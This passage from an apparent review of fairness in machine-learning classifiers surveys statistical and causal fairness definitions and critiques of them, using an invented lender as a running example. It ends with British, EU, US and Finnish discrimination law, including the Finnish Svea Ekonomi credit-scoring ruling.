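A classifier can also violate conditional statistical parity without discriminating. Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants for a job have high ability, and the rest have low ability. A coding test gives 1 point for high ability and, because of some bias, 1 extra point to every man. The company works out applicants' true ability from their past code and hires everyone whose ability is high. Sex has no influence on its decisions. But the applicants who scored exactly 1 are women with high ability and men with low ability, so at that score the company hires every woman and no man. If the test score is the critical feature, the company fails the condition badly.

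Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from observed data alone can have all six properties. To prove this, they compare two companies whose records look identical. Each company records every applicant's sex, whether the applicant passed a test, and whether the company chose them. All four combinations of sex and test result are equally common, and both companies choose men who passed and women who failed.

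At the first company, the test is biased so that able men pass and able women fail. The company corrects for this and chooses everyone with high ability, so there is no disparity. At the second, the test measures ability correctly, and the company chooses able men and less able women. An auditor with only the records cannot tell which company is which, and both violate conditional statistical parity. The auditor has to know how the test works to distinguish them.

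The fallback is to use measures that have only some of the properties. Dutta and colleagues tested three such measures by training neural networks to decide who should see a job advertisement. They penalised each network for disparity according to one of the measures. They used simulated data, so they knew the true non-exempt disparity.

| Simulated situation | Unique information | Parity given the critical feature | Parity given the critical feature and a chosen general one |
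|---|---|---|---|
| Critical and general features both biased | Helps | Helps slightly more | Helps most |
| Critical feature masks the disparity | Misses it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| General feature masks the disparity | Misses it | Misses it | Reduces it |
| Past decisions unbiased | No false alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

In the last situation, the two measures that raised false alarms made the networks much less accurate and slightly increased the true disparity. Penalties based on overall statistical parity or on equalised odds, which compares groups among people with the same true outcome, also missed both kinds of masking. The third measure detected masking well partly because the researchers knew which general feature to choose, which a real auditor would have to guess.

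In another experiment, networks were trained on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute and weekly hours as the critical feature. When a network was trained for overall parity, its output revealed more about gender among people who worked the same hours than in the whole population. This suggests that closing the overall gap can still leave a gap among comparable people, but without a causal model nobody can say how much of that remaining gap is a false positive. A similar experiment on the German Credit data is harder to interpret because that data does not reliably record sex.

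### Explaining a gap away

One objection to the condition is that a lender can explain away any gap by adding enough features to the legitimate list. Once the list includes every feature the classifier uses, everyone with the same listed features gets the same decision, and the condition holds automatically. The lender that uses income and district has an unexplained gap of 30 points when only income is on the list and none when district is added, though its overall gap is 40 points in both cases. Adding "relationship" to the list would likewise explain away the gap in a classifier that used it to favour husbands.

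Adding a feature to the list can count against the lender. In the example where district masks a gap, adding district reveals the gap. An auditor may therefore find hidden gaps by repeating the comparison with longer lists, but this cannot correct a list that already has too many features.

A common reply is that someone other than the lender should choose the list of legitimate features. Žliobaitė and colleagues want the law or experts in the field to do so, and Dutta and colleagues suggest involving lawyers and social scientists. If they settle the list before anyone looks at the decisions, the lender cannot pick whichever features make its gap disappear. But the experts would still have to decide whether district belongs on the list. An auditor can at least report how much of the gap each feature explains. Here, the report would show that 30 of the 40 points depend on accepting district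 as legitimate, so anyone who rejects that feature would know how much of the gap remained unexplained.

### Small cells and continuous features

A second objection is that the condition becomes hard to check as the list of legitimate features grows. Ten yes-or-no features already have more combinations than the lender has applicants. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that if everyone is unique, an auditor has nobody to compare them with and will observe no discrimination. Even 20 people from each group with the same combination are too few. If the lender approves about half of them, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' approval rates is about 31 percentage points.

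Some values of the legitimate features may occur in only one group. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines its fairness condition only for values that occur in both. If every steady earner belonged to group A and every unsteady earner to group B, there would be nothing to compare, and any classifier would pass.

One remedy is to compare similar people instead of identical ones. Žliobaitė and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort people in the Adult data into 5 to 16 groups. They left out gender and features closely tied to it, such as relationship and occupation, so that the clusters would not simply separate men from women. Their local methods again removed nearly all the bad discrimination, while the older methods overcorrected. However, people in the same cluster can still differ in legitimate ways. If the invented lender put steady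 and unsteady earners in one cluster, its income-only classifier would appear to have 20 unexplained points.

The optimal-transport method needs several people at each level of the legitimate features. Few people have exactly the same income in dollars, so a lender would have to sort incomes into bands. Narrow bands contain few people, but widening them mixes people with quite different incomes.

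A comparison between groups can use average scores or the whole distribution of scores, and the choice matters. Sargeant and Magnusson, who propose a variant called conditional estimation parity, state the ordinary condition in terms of average predictions. Suppose all steady earners in one group score 0.6, while half of those in another score 0.4 and half score 0.8. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second. The optimal-transport paper avoids this problem by requiring the whole distribution of scores to match across groups.

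A protected attribute can also have many values, as age does. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) presents a training method for protected attributes that are continuous or consist of many numbers. The method penalises a model when its average prediction varies with the attribute. It compares only averages and does not condition on legitimate features, so it would penalise a lender's model for a gap between younger and older applicants even if income explained the whole gap. The lender could apply the method separately within each income band, but would then need enough applicants of different ages in every band.

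## Causal paths from a protected attribute to a decision

A record of applicants and decisions does not show what caused what, and some judgements about fairness depend on causes. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives an invented example in which almost all male job applicants have a criminal conviction and almost no female applicants do. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, compared with 1% and 5% of women. Overall, it hires 6.0% of people with convictions and 5.2% of people without, so convictions do not seem to count against applicants. But if convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of the people who had one and 12.5% of the rest. The overall rates hide the employer's preference for people without convictions because it also prefers men, who are much more likely to have one.

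A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one fact to another means that the first influences the second. In the invented lender's graph, arrows run from group to income and from group to district. This assumes that group membership causes the differences between the groups, perhaps through schools, employers and landlords. An arrow also runs to the decision from each feature the lender uses. A path is a chain of arrows followed forwards. If the lender uses income alone, the only path from group to the decision runs through income. Using district as well adds a second path through district, and using group itself adds a direct arrow from group to the decision.

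### Resolving and proxy variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use such graphs in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They define a resolving variable as a feature that a protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if at least one path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

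Whether the lender shows unresolved discrimination therefore depends on whether people accept income as a resolving variable. If they do, the lender that uses income alone shows none, although it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If they don't, perhaps because local employers refuse to hire members of group B, the same decisions show unresolved discrimination. Using district as well opens another path from group to decision, so the lender then shows unresolved discrimination even if income is resolving, unless district is resolving too.

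Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy variable, in contrast, as a feature that the protected attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. Names and languages spoken at home are examples. On what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every path is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, while on the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If nobody has labelled district as either a resolving variable or a proxy, the skeptic objects to the lender's use of it and the benevolent observer does not.

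A predictor *R* shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy *P* if

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all *p* and *p*′,

where "do" means that somebody sets the proxy to that value, instead of merely observing it. Deleting the proxy does not always achieve this. Suppose that living in the South lowers people's savings by $1,000, and the lender uses savings. Deleting district leaves that $1,000 in the savings figure. To cancel it, the lender has to look at district and add $1,000 for applicants from the South.

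### Counterfactual fairness

The definition in *Counterfactual Fairness*, by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), is stricter. Let *G* be a person's group, *X* their other features and *D* the decision. Write *D*<sub>*G*←*b*</sub> for the decision they would have received in group *b*. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

P(*D*<sub>*G*←*a*</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*D*<sub>*G*←*b*</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*)

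for every decision *y*, every *x*, and every pair of groups *a* and *b*. The ordinary pair test changes the group entry on an application and leaves the rest alone. Here, everything that group influences changes with it, including income and district.

To work out the answer, we need equations for how each feature arises. Suppose each applicant has some amount of bad luck, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. People in group A have a steady income if their bad luck is below 0.6, and people in group B if it is below 0.4. This reproduces the shares in the lender's data. Now take a steady earner from group A:

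1. Infer the background factor from what we know. This person's bad luck must be below 0.6.
2. Change the group to B, which lowers the cut-off to 0.4.
3. Work out the new income. It is steady with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

The lender that uses income alone would certainly approve this applicant if they were in group A, but with a probability of two thirds if they were in group B. It therefore fails this test, although it passes the pair test.

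Counterfactual fairness can require a decision-maker to use a protected attribute. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that knows only the colour of the car will overcharge them. If it also knows race, it can separate the two reasons for choosing red, which makes its prices counterfactually fair in a linear model. But its classifier is not legitimate, because race can make two people with the same car pay different prices.

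### Barring everything that group influences

The simplest way to be counterfactually fair is to use only features that the protected attribute does not influence. Cooper and Bousdira turn this into a rule they call fairness through causal independence. It bars every feature that can be reached from a protected attribute by following the arrows in the causal graph.

One proposal is to bar the features that a protected attribute causes, directly or indirectly, rather than every feature logically linked to it. For example, people on maternity leave must have a job, so a rule that barred maternity leave and everything logically linked to it would also bar employment. In a causal graph, the arrow runs from employment to maternity leave, so a rule that barred only maternity leave and its effects would not bar employment. However, if employers discriminate by sex, another arrow runs from sex to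 employment, and the causal rule would bar employment as an effect of sex.

The rule can bar almost every feature, because race and sex influence so much of people's lives and a weak influence counts as much as a strong one. The invented lender is left with no features and can only approve everyone or refuse everyone. Kusner and colleagues had the same problem with survey data on 21,790 American law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, but believed that race and sex influenced both.

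The solution was to estimate something that race and sex do not influence. One model inferred each student's unobserved "knowledge", and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.873 with all the features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with knowledge and 0.918 with the unexplained parts. The loss of accuracy is small, but the result is fair only if the unexplained parts are free of racial influence. If poor schools hold back some black students more than others, the unexplained parts still include some of that harm.

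### Sorting paths instead of features

Nabi and Shpitser sort the paths into allowed and disallowed, and define discrimination as an effect along a disallowed path. The path from sex through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be acceptable for a construction job but discriminatory for an accounting job. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) apply this to individuals in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*: the decision must be the one the person would have received if their protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that this is the same as counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair.

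Sorting paths allows finer distinctions than sorting features. Suppose that, unlike in the invented data, steady jobs were scarcer in the South. One path would then run from group directly to income, and another from group through district to income. Anyone sorting features has to accept or reject income as a whole, and if income is resolving, it blocks both paths. Sorting paths would make it possible to accept the direct path and reject the one through district. However, it requires many judgements, which Kilbertus and colleagues call "tedious in practice".

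We can also measure how much of a gap each path accounts for, but the answer depends on which feature we change first. The lender that uses income and district approves 92% of group A and 52% of group B. If group B kept its own incomes but lived where group A lives, its approval rate would rise to 88%, so the path through district would account for 36 points. If we instead give group B the incomes of group A first, its rate is 68%, and changing districts then raises it to 92%, a difference of 24 points. District matters less after the change in incomes because it affects only unsteady earners, and group B then has fewer of them. The 30 unexplained points in the earlier split of this gap are the average of 36 and 24.

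Nabi and Shpitser remove an unfair effect by finding, among the models that keep the effect within chosen limits, the one closest to the data. To make a prediction about someone, they average over the features on unfair paths, so they lose the information those features carry about that person. Chiappa and Gillam correct the features instead. If unfair marking lowers test scores in group B by 5 points, an applicant from group B who scored 62 is treated as having scored 67, and one who scored 70 as having scored 75, so the better applicant still ranks higher. This correction makes the decision depend on group, so it conflicts with the definition of a legitimate classifier, just as the fair insurer does.

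### Admissible variables and business necessity

In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) return to sorting features. They call a feature admissible if the protected attribute may influence the outcome through it, and inadmissible otherwise. They define justifiable fairness causally, and the condition of that name described earlier derives from their definition. It requires that if we fix the admissible features, alone or with any of the others, changing the protected attribute makes no difference to the outcome. They prove that a process is justifiably fair if every path from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible feature.

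Users of Salimi and colleagues' program only have to list the admissible features, which is much easier than drawing a whole causal graph. The program checks whether the inadmissible features still help predict the outcome in the training data once the admissible ones are known. If they do, it adds and deletes records until they no longer help. On the Adult data, one version removed almost half the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%.

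Dutta and colleagues object that tracing paths can excuse discrimination when two features reveal group only in combination. Suppose a lender gives each applicant one of two tests, chosen by a coin toss. Everyone in group A would pass the first test and fail the second, and everyone in group B would do the reverse. Neither the result nor the choice of test reveals anyone's group by itself. But a lender that approves people who passed the first test or failed the second approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. Every path from group to the decision runs through the test result, so if the result is admissible, the lender counts as justifiably fair.

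Another approach borrows the idea of business necessity from American employment law. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) divides a gap between groups into direct effects, indirect effects through features such as income, and spurious effects, which come from shared causes of group and outcome. It sets aside the effects that business necessity covers. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), Plečko and Bareinboim later divided these effects further, so that any single intermediate feature or shared cause can count as a business necessity.

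*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses this idea to connect two definitions of fairness that usually conflict. If no mechanism counts as a business necessity, the groups should have equal approval rates, which is statistical parity. As more mechanisms count as necessary, the requirement moves towards predictive parity, under which the same prediction implies the same chance of repayment in both groups.

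*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes strong from weak business necessity. Under the strong version, a path is acceptable without further conditions. Under the weak version, the path may carry a difference in predicted risk, but turning the predictions into yes-or-no decisions must not widen that difference. When the invented lender uses income alone, the average predicted chance of repayment is 70.8% in group A and 63.2% in group B, a gap of 7.6 points. The threshold widens this to a gap of 20 points in approvals, of which weak necessity would allow only 7.6.

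The approaches ask people to sort different things:

| Approach | What someone has to sort | Does the lender that uses income alone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Features, into resolving ones and others | If income is resolving |
| Kusner and colleagues | Only the protected attributes | No |
| Cooper and Bousdira | Only the protected attributes | No |
| Nabi and Shpitser; Chiappa and Gillam | Paths | If the path through income is allowed |
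| Salimi and colleagues | Features, into admissible and inadmissible | If income is admissible |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Kinds of effect, or the variables that carry them | If income is a business necessity in the strong sense |

The business-necessity approach is already used to test language models. *PopResume* (2026) examines models that screen résumés and divides the features on the causal paths from a protected attribute to the decision into business necessities and "redlining" features.

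### The Berkeley admissions case

Most of these papers discuss the Berkeley admissions figures, in which women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall but at a slightly higher rate within departments, because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. In the usual causal graph, arrows run from sex to department and from department to admission. Sex may also have a direct effect on admission, but the figures within departments suggest that this effect did not harm women overall.

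Whether the university treated women fairly then depends on the path through department. Salimi and colleagues call department admissible, and Chiappa and Gillam say that its effect is "not unfair". The reason Kusner and colleagues give is that applicants choose their department, and that free will overrides whatever cultural conditions led men and women to choose differently. This reason seems inadequate, because unfair treatment can shape a woman's choice, as when her teachers tell her that mathematics is for boys.

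In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) describe two ways in which the path from sex through department to admission could be unfair. If society discourages women from some subjects, the arrow from sex to department is unfair, though the college may not be responsible for it. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women preferred, the arrow from department to admission would be unfair, and the college would be to blame. Admission records cannot show whether either of these happened or whether women chose freely among departments whose sizes were set for good reasons. To find out, one would need to know how the college set the number of places in each department.

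Even the comparison within departments depends on the causal graph. Salimi and colleagues imagine a two-department college that admits every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half the men and half the women are qualified.

| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80% | 100% |
| Department B | 20% | 44% |
| Whole college | 50% | 50% |

Women do worse in both departments even though nobody considers their sex. This happens because qualifications influence which department people apply to. Only a tenth of the men apply to department A, and all of them are qualified, whereas half the women apply there, and a fifth of those women are unqualified. Someone who compared men and women within departments, as people do for Berkeley, would accuse this college of discrimination.

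### Whether sex or race is a separate cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They deny that it makes sense to draw sex as one point in a graph with arrows leading out to its effects. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one could change any one mechanism in the graph and leave the others as they were. Without this assumption, nobody could separate a direct effect from an indirect one.
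2. A graph with an arrow from sex to department choice therefore assumes that sex would still be the same thing, with the same other effects, if that arrow were gone.
3. But some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. That mathematics is "a male-y thing" is one of the facts that give being male or female its social meaning.
4. If a feature is part of what makes a category what it is, changing the feature changes the category.
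5. So there is no separate thing, sex on its own, whose direct effect on admissions we could measure while holding department fixed.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which it supports with a comparison to religion. Attending Mass is part of what being Catholic is. It does not cause people to be Catholic, and being Catholic does not cause it the way a thrown rock breaks a window. A single Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

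Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that we should first describe what makes up a social category and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong. They hold that the link between sex and department choice is part of what makes sex discrimination a moral problem, so an analyst should not treat it as background to adjust for.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, replied to earlier critics of modularity that we can reason about an intervention even if nobody could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the intervention would change the thing being studied, which is a problem whether or not anyone could carry it out. If you remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, for example, you get a hydroxide ion, and you can no longer learn about water by studying it.

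Kusner and colleagues defended treating race and sex as causes three years earlier. They see "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible separately. For instance, researchers who swap the names on job applications change the race that an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to study proxies such as names, because race itself is so hard to intervene on. This is a good defence when the question is how the decision-maker behaves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell an employer that a particular Catholic never goes to Mass and observe the response, but they deny that this would isolate the effect of being Catholic.

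The objection is weaker against the arrows that lead into a classifier's decision. A classifier is a program, so an auditor can change the group entry and nothing else, which is all the pair test requires. The objection is stronger against the arrows from group to income and district, which counterfactual fairness and all the path-based methods need, but how much stronger depends on the feature. Choice of subject may well be part of what sex means in a society, while a preference for red cars is probably not part of what race means. The argument therefore gives a reason to distrust some causal graphs of social categories, but it doesn't show that all of them are misconceived.

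### Why data often cannot settle the graph

Even someone who rejects that objection has to find the right graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based on observed data alone can always determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables. They describe two graphs that produce identical data, though group influences the predictor only through a resolving variable in the first and also by other routes in the second. The data match only because certain effects cancel exactly, which statisticians often assume does not happen. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancelling is natural in predictors, since designers may build it in on purpose.

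The invented lender's data are ambiguous even without a coincidence. Suppose the groups are religions. People may move to a district because others of their religion live there, or they may adopt the religion of the district where they grew up. The arrow between group and district could therefore point either way, and the lender's table would be the same. Cooper and Bousdira's rule bars only features that group influences, so whether the lender may use district depends on the arrow's direction. Kusner and colleagues' remedy is to treat the causes of a protected attribute as protected too, which would bar the lender from using district in either case.

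Judgements about individuals need even stronger assumptions. Under the equations about bad luck, the income-only lender would have decided differently for 200 of the 1,000 applicants if they had belonged to the other group. If a person's income in group A and their income in group B instead depended on two unrelated kinds of luck, the table would again look the same, but 520 decisions would change. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They suggest treating a causal model as provisional and, where several are plausible, requiring a classifier to be approximately fair under all of them.

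Unrecorded causes can also bias estimates of these effects. Suppose that poor health makes people less likely to have a steady income and less likely to repay, and the lender has no data on health. If steady incomes are rarer in group B, the people in group B who have one may be unusually healthy. Comparing steady earners from the two groups would then understate any direct effect of group on repayment, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. Chiappa and Gillam suggest estimating the hidden cause with a statistical model, which requires assumptions about that cause. Nabi and Shpitser say that if the data and assumptions do not determine an unfair effect, nobody can remove it without assuming more. In areas such as predicting reoffending, they would rather admit failure for now than apply a faulty correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

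## Characteristics the law bars as reasons for a decision

Courts also ask what caused a decision, but without a causal graph and only where a statute applies. Discrimination law applies to specific combinations of characteristic, setting and conduct, so it does not give a lender a simple list of columns to delete.

### What a legal list attaches to

Under British law, as Sargeant and Magnusson describe it, a discrimination claim requires one of the nine protected characteristics, a relationship that the Equality Act covers (such as lender and customer), and conduct that the Act prohibits. A lender that stores applicants' religion but never acts on it has not discriminated. They suggest that even a model with a protected attribute among its inputs may avoid direct discrimination if it treats nobody less favourably.

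That opening is narrow because the law compares people with each other. If the hypothetical lender uses group membership to approve applicants with unsteady earnings from group A, it discriminates directly, even though nobody in group B loses a loan they would have got under the income-only rule.

American law has separate anti-discrimination statutes for employment (1964), housing (1968) and lending (1974). Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, connect these statutes to "anti-classification", the principle that decisions should not take protected attributes into account. The protected attributes vary by statute. The Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not, while the credit statute covers marital status and income from public assistance. A mortgage lender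 has to follow both statutes, but a lender that makes only car loans has to follow just the credit statute of the two.

European Union law also protects different characteristics in different areas of life. Haipola notes that people's protection against private companies comes from several directives. The directives on race and sex cover goods and services, including credit. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment, although member states can go further, and Finland does.

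### Where a barred characteristic becomes an allowed one

Until December 2012, an exception in an EU directive let insurers use sex to set premiums, but only if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down without needing to find the insurers' statistics wrong, because an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums.

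The law still allows some insurance to differ by sex. Sargeant and Magnusson point to an exception in the Equality Act that permits distinctions by sex, pregnancy, marriage and gender reassignment if they are reasonable and based on reliable actuarial data. The exception is part of the Act's rules on work, so it covers insurance that people get through their jobs. The law can therefore allow the same statistics about a person to be used in one policy but not in another.

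The law treats age more leniently in finance. In explaining the 2012 exception, the British government called age "a key risk factor" for medical conditions, driving, insurance claims and repaying loans (quoted in Sargeant and Magnusson). A British lender may take age into account if its information about age is relevant to the risk and comes from a source it can reasonably rely on.

| Characteristic | Setting | May the decision depend on it? |
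|---|---|---|
| Sex | Individual insurance premiums, EU | No, since December 2012 |
| Sex | Insurance through work, UK | Yes, with reliable data, if reasonable |
| Age | Financial services, UK | Yes, with relevant and reliable information |
| Age | Credit scoring, US (Regulation B) | Yes, but not against applicants who are 62 or over |
| Age | Credit scoring, Finland | Mainly for young applicants |
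| Sex | Credit scoring, Finland | No |

A lender that operates in all three jurisdictions can't give its programmers one instruction about the age column.

### Motive and defences

Motive is irrelevant to direct discrimination in the UK. The leading illustration is the 2009 *JFS* case, about a Jewish school in London that gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish. Recognition depended on the mother's descent or conversion. The Supreme Court held, by five to four, that this was a test of ethnic origin and therefore direct race discrimination, although the judges accepted that nobody at the school was prejudiced.

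Sargeant and Magnusson call the absence of a defence significant and contrast it with American law. The rule has exceptions. An employer or lender can justify direct age discrimination as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and the Act exempts some specific cases, such as jobs that require a person of one sex. But a lender that used race could not defend itself by proving that race improved its predictions.

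In the US, disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent. An employer accused of it can offer a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason, and the employee can then try to show that the reason is a pretext. The employer is claiming that the protected attribute was not the reason, which is closer to a denial than to the excuse for disparate treatment that Sargeant and Magnusson describe. Employers have a true defence if sex, religion or national origin is a genuine occupational qualification, but there is no such defence for race.

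The contrast on motive narrows when a policy explicitly classifies people by a protected characteristic. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer kept fertile women out of jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The US Supreme Court held that the absence of malice did not excuse a policy that explicitly classified people by sex. An American lender that used race as an input would therefore gain little by pleading good intentions. Intent matters much more when the lender uses some other feature that the claimant says stands in for race.

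Keswani and Celis describe how California, after banning the use of race in public university admissions, guaranteed places to the top 4% of students in each district. The rule does not mention race, but its supporters hoped it would keep classes diverse. It is an example of people choosing a feature because it is a proxy, with a motive most would consider kind. One analysis that Keswani and Celis cite suggests that replacing the earlier policy lowered the degree attainment and later wages of under-represented minorities. They use the episode to argue that formal neutrality does little to reduce inequality.

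### Exact proxies

Under British law, using a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, even if the decision-maker never names the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

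Sargeant and Magnusson define an exact proxy as a feature that corresponds exactly to the protected characteristic. Pension status does not fit that definition across the whole population, because many women were below pension age and many men were above it. Among people aged 60 to 64, however, all women qualified and no men did. Pension status and age together revealed sex, which makes the combination a complex proxy in the sense described earlier. The court could see this because the statute that set the two pension ages was public. A combination of 30 features inside a credit model might match sex just as closely without anyone noticing.

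A rule that excludes pregnant people harms only women, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. Courts have nevertheless accepted pregnancy as an exact proxy for sex. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman, and its defenders pointed out that no man had applied for the job. The European Court of Justice held that she needed no male comparison because only women can be refused work because of pregnancy. The pair test could not have produced a male comparison, for the same reason that it failed in the parental-leave example.

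The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976). It held that a company's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, partly because women who were not pregnant lost nothing. Congress reversed this two years later by adding pregnancy to the definition of sex discrimination at work. British law now lists pregnancy and maternity as a separate characteristic, so a claimant there no longer needs the proxy argument either.

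The American case closest to *James* is *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993). A company dismissed a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension, which depended on years of service, was due to vest. Older workers have usually served longer, but the Supreme Court held that age and years of service are distinct, so a decision based on one is not necessarily based on the other. It left open the case of an employer that targets employees by pension status because it assumes they are old. The employer's belief about the proxy would then matter as much as the proxy's accuracy.

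A criterion that is an exact proxy for a protected characteristic can stop being one when the law changes, even if its wording stays the same. In *Bull v Hall* (2013), two hotel owners let double rooms only to married couples and turned away two men in a civil partnership. Only a man and a woman could marry at the time, and a majority of the Supreme Court treated the rule as direct discrimination by sexual orientation. Same-sex couples have been able to marry in England since 2014, and men and women have had the same state pension age since 2018. Neither "married" nor "pensioner" would now identify the protected characteristic in the same way.

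A strong association between a feature and a protected characteristic is not enough to make using the feature direct discrimination. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The Supreme Court held that this was not direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because people of any orientation can support gay marriage. Using district in the lending example would not by itself be direct discrimination either, since a fifth of each group lives outside the district where most of that group lives. It could still be indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify. But if the lender chose district because of who lives there, group would be its real reason, and the discrimination would be direct even though district is an imperfect proxy.

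The rule therefore draws a very sharp line through something that varies by degree. The exact-proxy rule might not cover a district whose residents are 99% group B and 1% group A, but it would cover one whose residents are all group B. Sargeant and Magnusson still think the doctrine makes direct discrimination by algorithms more likely in the UK than American writing suggests, because deleting the protected column does not prevent it. They say EU law takes the same approach.

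### Legal causation

Lawyers ask two questions about causation: whether the result would have happened but for the act, and whether the act was a substantial enough cause to make someone legally responsible. Sargeant and Magnusson concentrate on the first. In direct discrimination, the protected characteristic causes the less favourable treatment, so a court asks whether the applicant would have got the same decision without the characteristic.

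This is close to the pair test. Under the lender's most accurate classifier, an unsteady earner from group B would have got the loan but for their group. However, the legal question is about one person who lost something, rather than about the whole classifier as in the pair test. A steady earner from group B gets the loan anyway, so they have no complaint even though the classifier relies on group.

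A strict but-for test can also miss a protected characteristic that was sufficient for the decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an unsteady income and everyone from group B. An applicant from group B with an unsteady income would have been refused whatever their group, so their group membership fails the test. British courts avoid this result by asking whether the characteristic had a significant influence on the decision. American employment law has a similar "motivating factor" rule, though it limits what the employee can recover.

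In Sargeant and Magnusson's framework, the characteristic can affect the decision in two ways. The lender may value the same outcome differently for different groups, for example by requiring a 70% chance of repayment from group B but 50% from group A because it dislikes lending to group B. Or the lender may apply the same threshold to everyone but use group membership to estimate each person's chance of repayment. Economists call the first taste-based discrimination and the second statistical discrimination. A direct discrimination claim can succeed in either case, and accurate statistics are not a defence.

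None of this requires a model of how group affects income or repayment. The court asks why the lender decided as it did, and that part of the causal graph is the least vulnerable to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. British law also gives claimants some help with opaque systems. Once they prove facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred, the defendant must prove that it did not, which is hard for a lender that cannot explain its own model.

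### The Finnish credit case

In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated part of Finland. The finance company, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to give a reason, and then that it had based the decision on a statistical credit score.

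He had no record of missed payments, either with the company or in the national credit file. The company never asked about his income. Its decision rested on a score from an outside provider, based on his gender, age, first language and place of residence. The provider had worked out how common bad credit records were in each group and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

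The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal ruled against the company in decision 216/2017, which EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to 21 March 2018. It prohibited the practice and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if the company continued it. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* classes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The company said it would appeal but never did.

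The tribunal accepted that lenders exist to make a profit and that assessing creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but it objected to the means. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, it applied the earlier tests of relevance and permissibility as follows.

| Feature | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Income, spending, debts, assets, guarantees, type of employment | Relevant and permitted, but the company had not used them |
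| Age | Not acceptable here; it might be for young people with little credit history |
| First language | Not acceptable, because it separates people along ethnic lines |
| Place of residence | Not acceptable, because the company had no evidence that it shows an individual's ability to repay |
| Gender | Prohibited whatever it predicts |

The Finnish financial regulator (FIN-FSA, 2020) reports that the tribunal found the use of language as an input "particularly reprehensible" and the use of gender prohibited without exception. The Finnish list of protected characteristics is longer than the British one. It includes language, opinion, trade union activity and "other personal characteristics", which could cover characteristics such as residence. British law has no such category, so a British court would probably have had to treat residence as a neutral feature.

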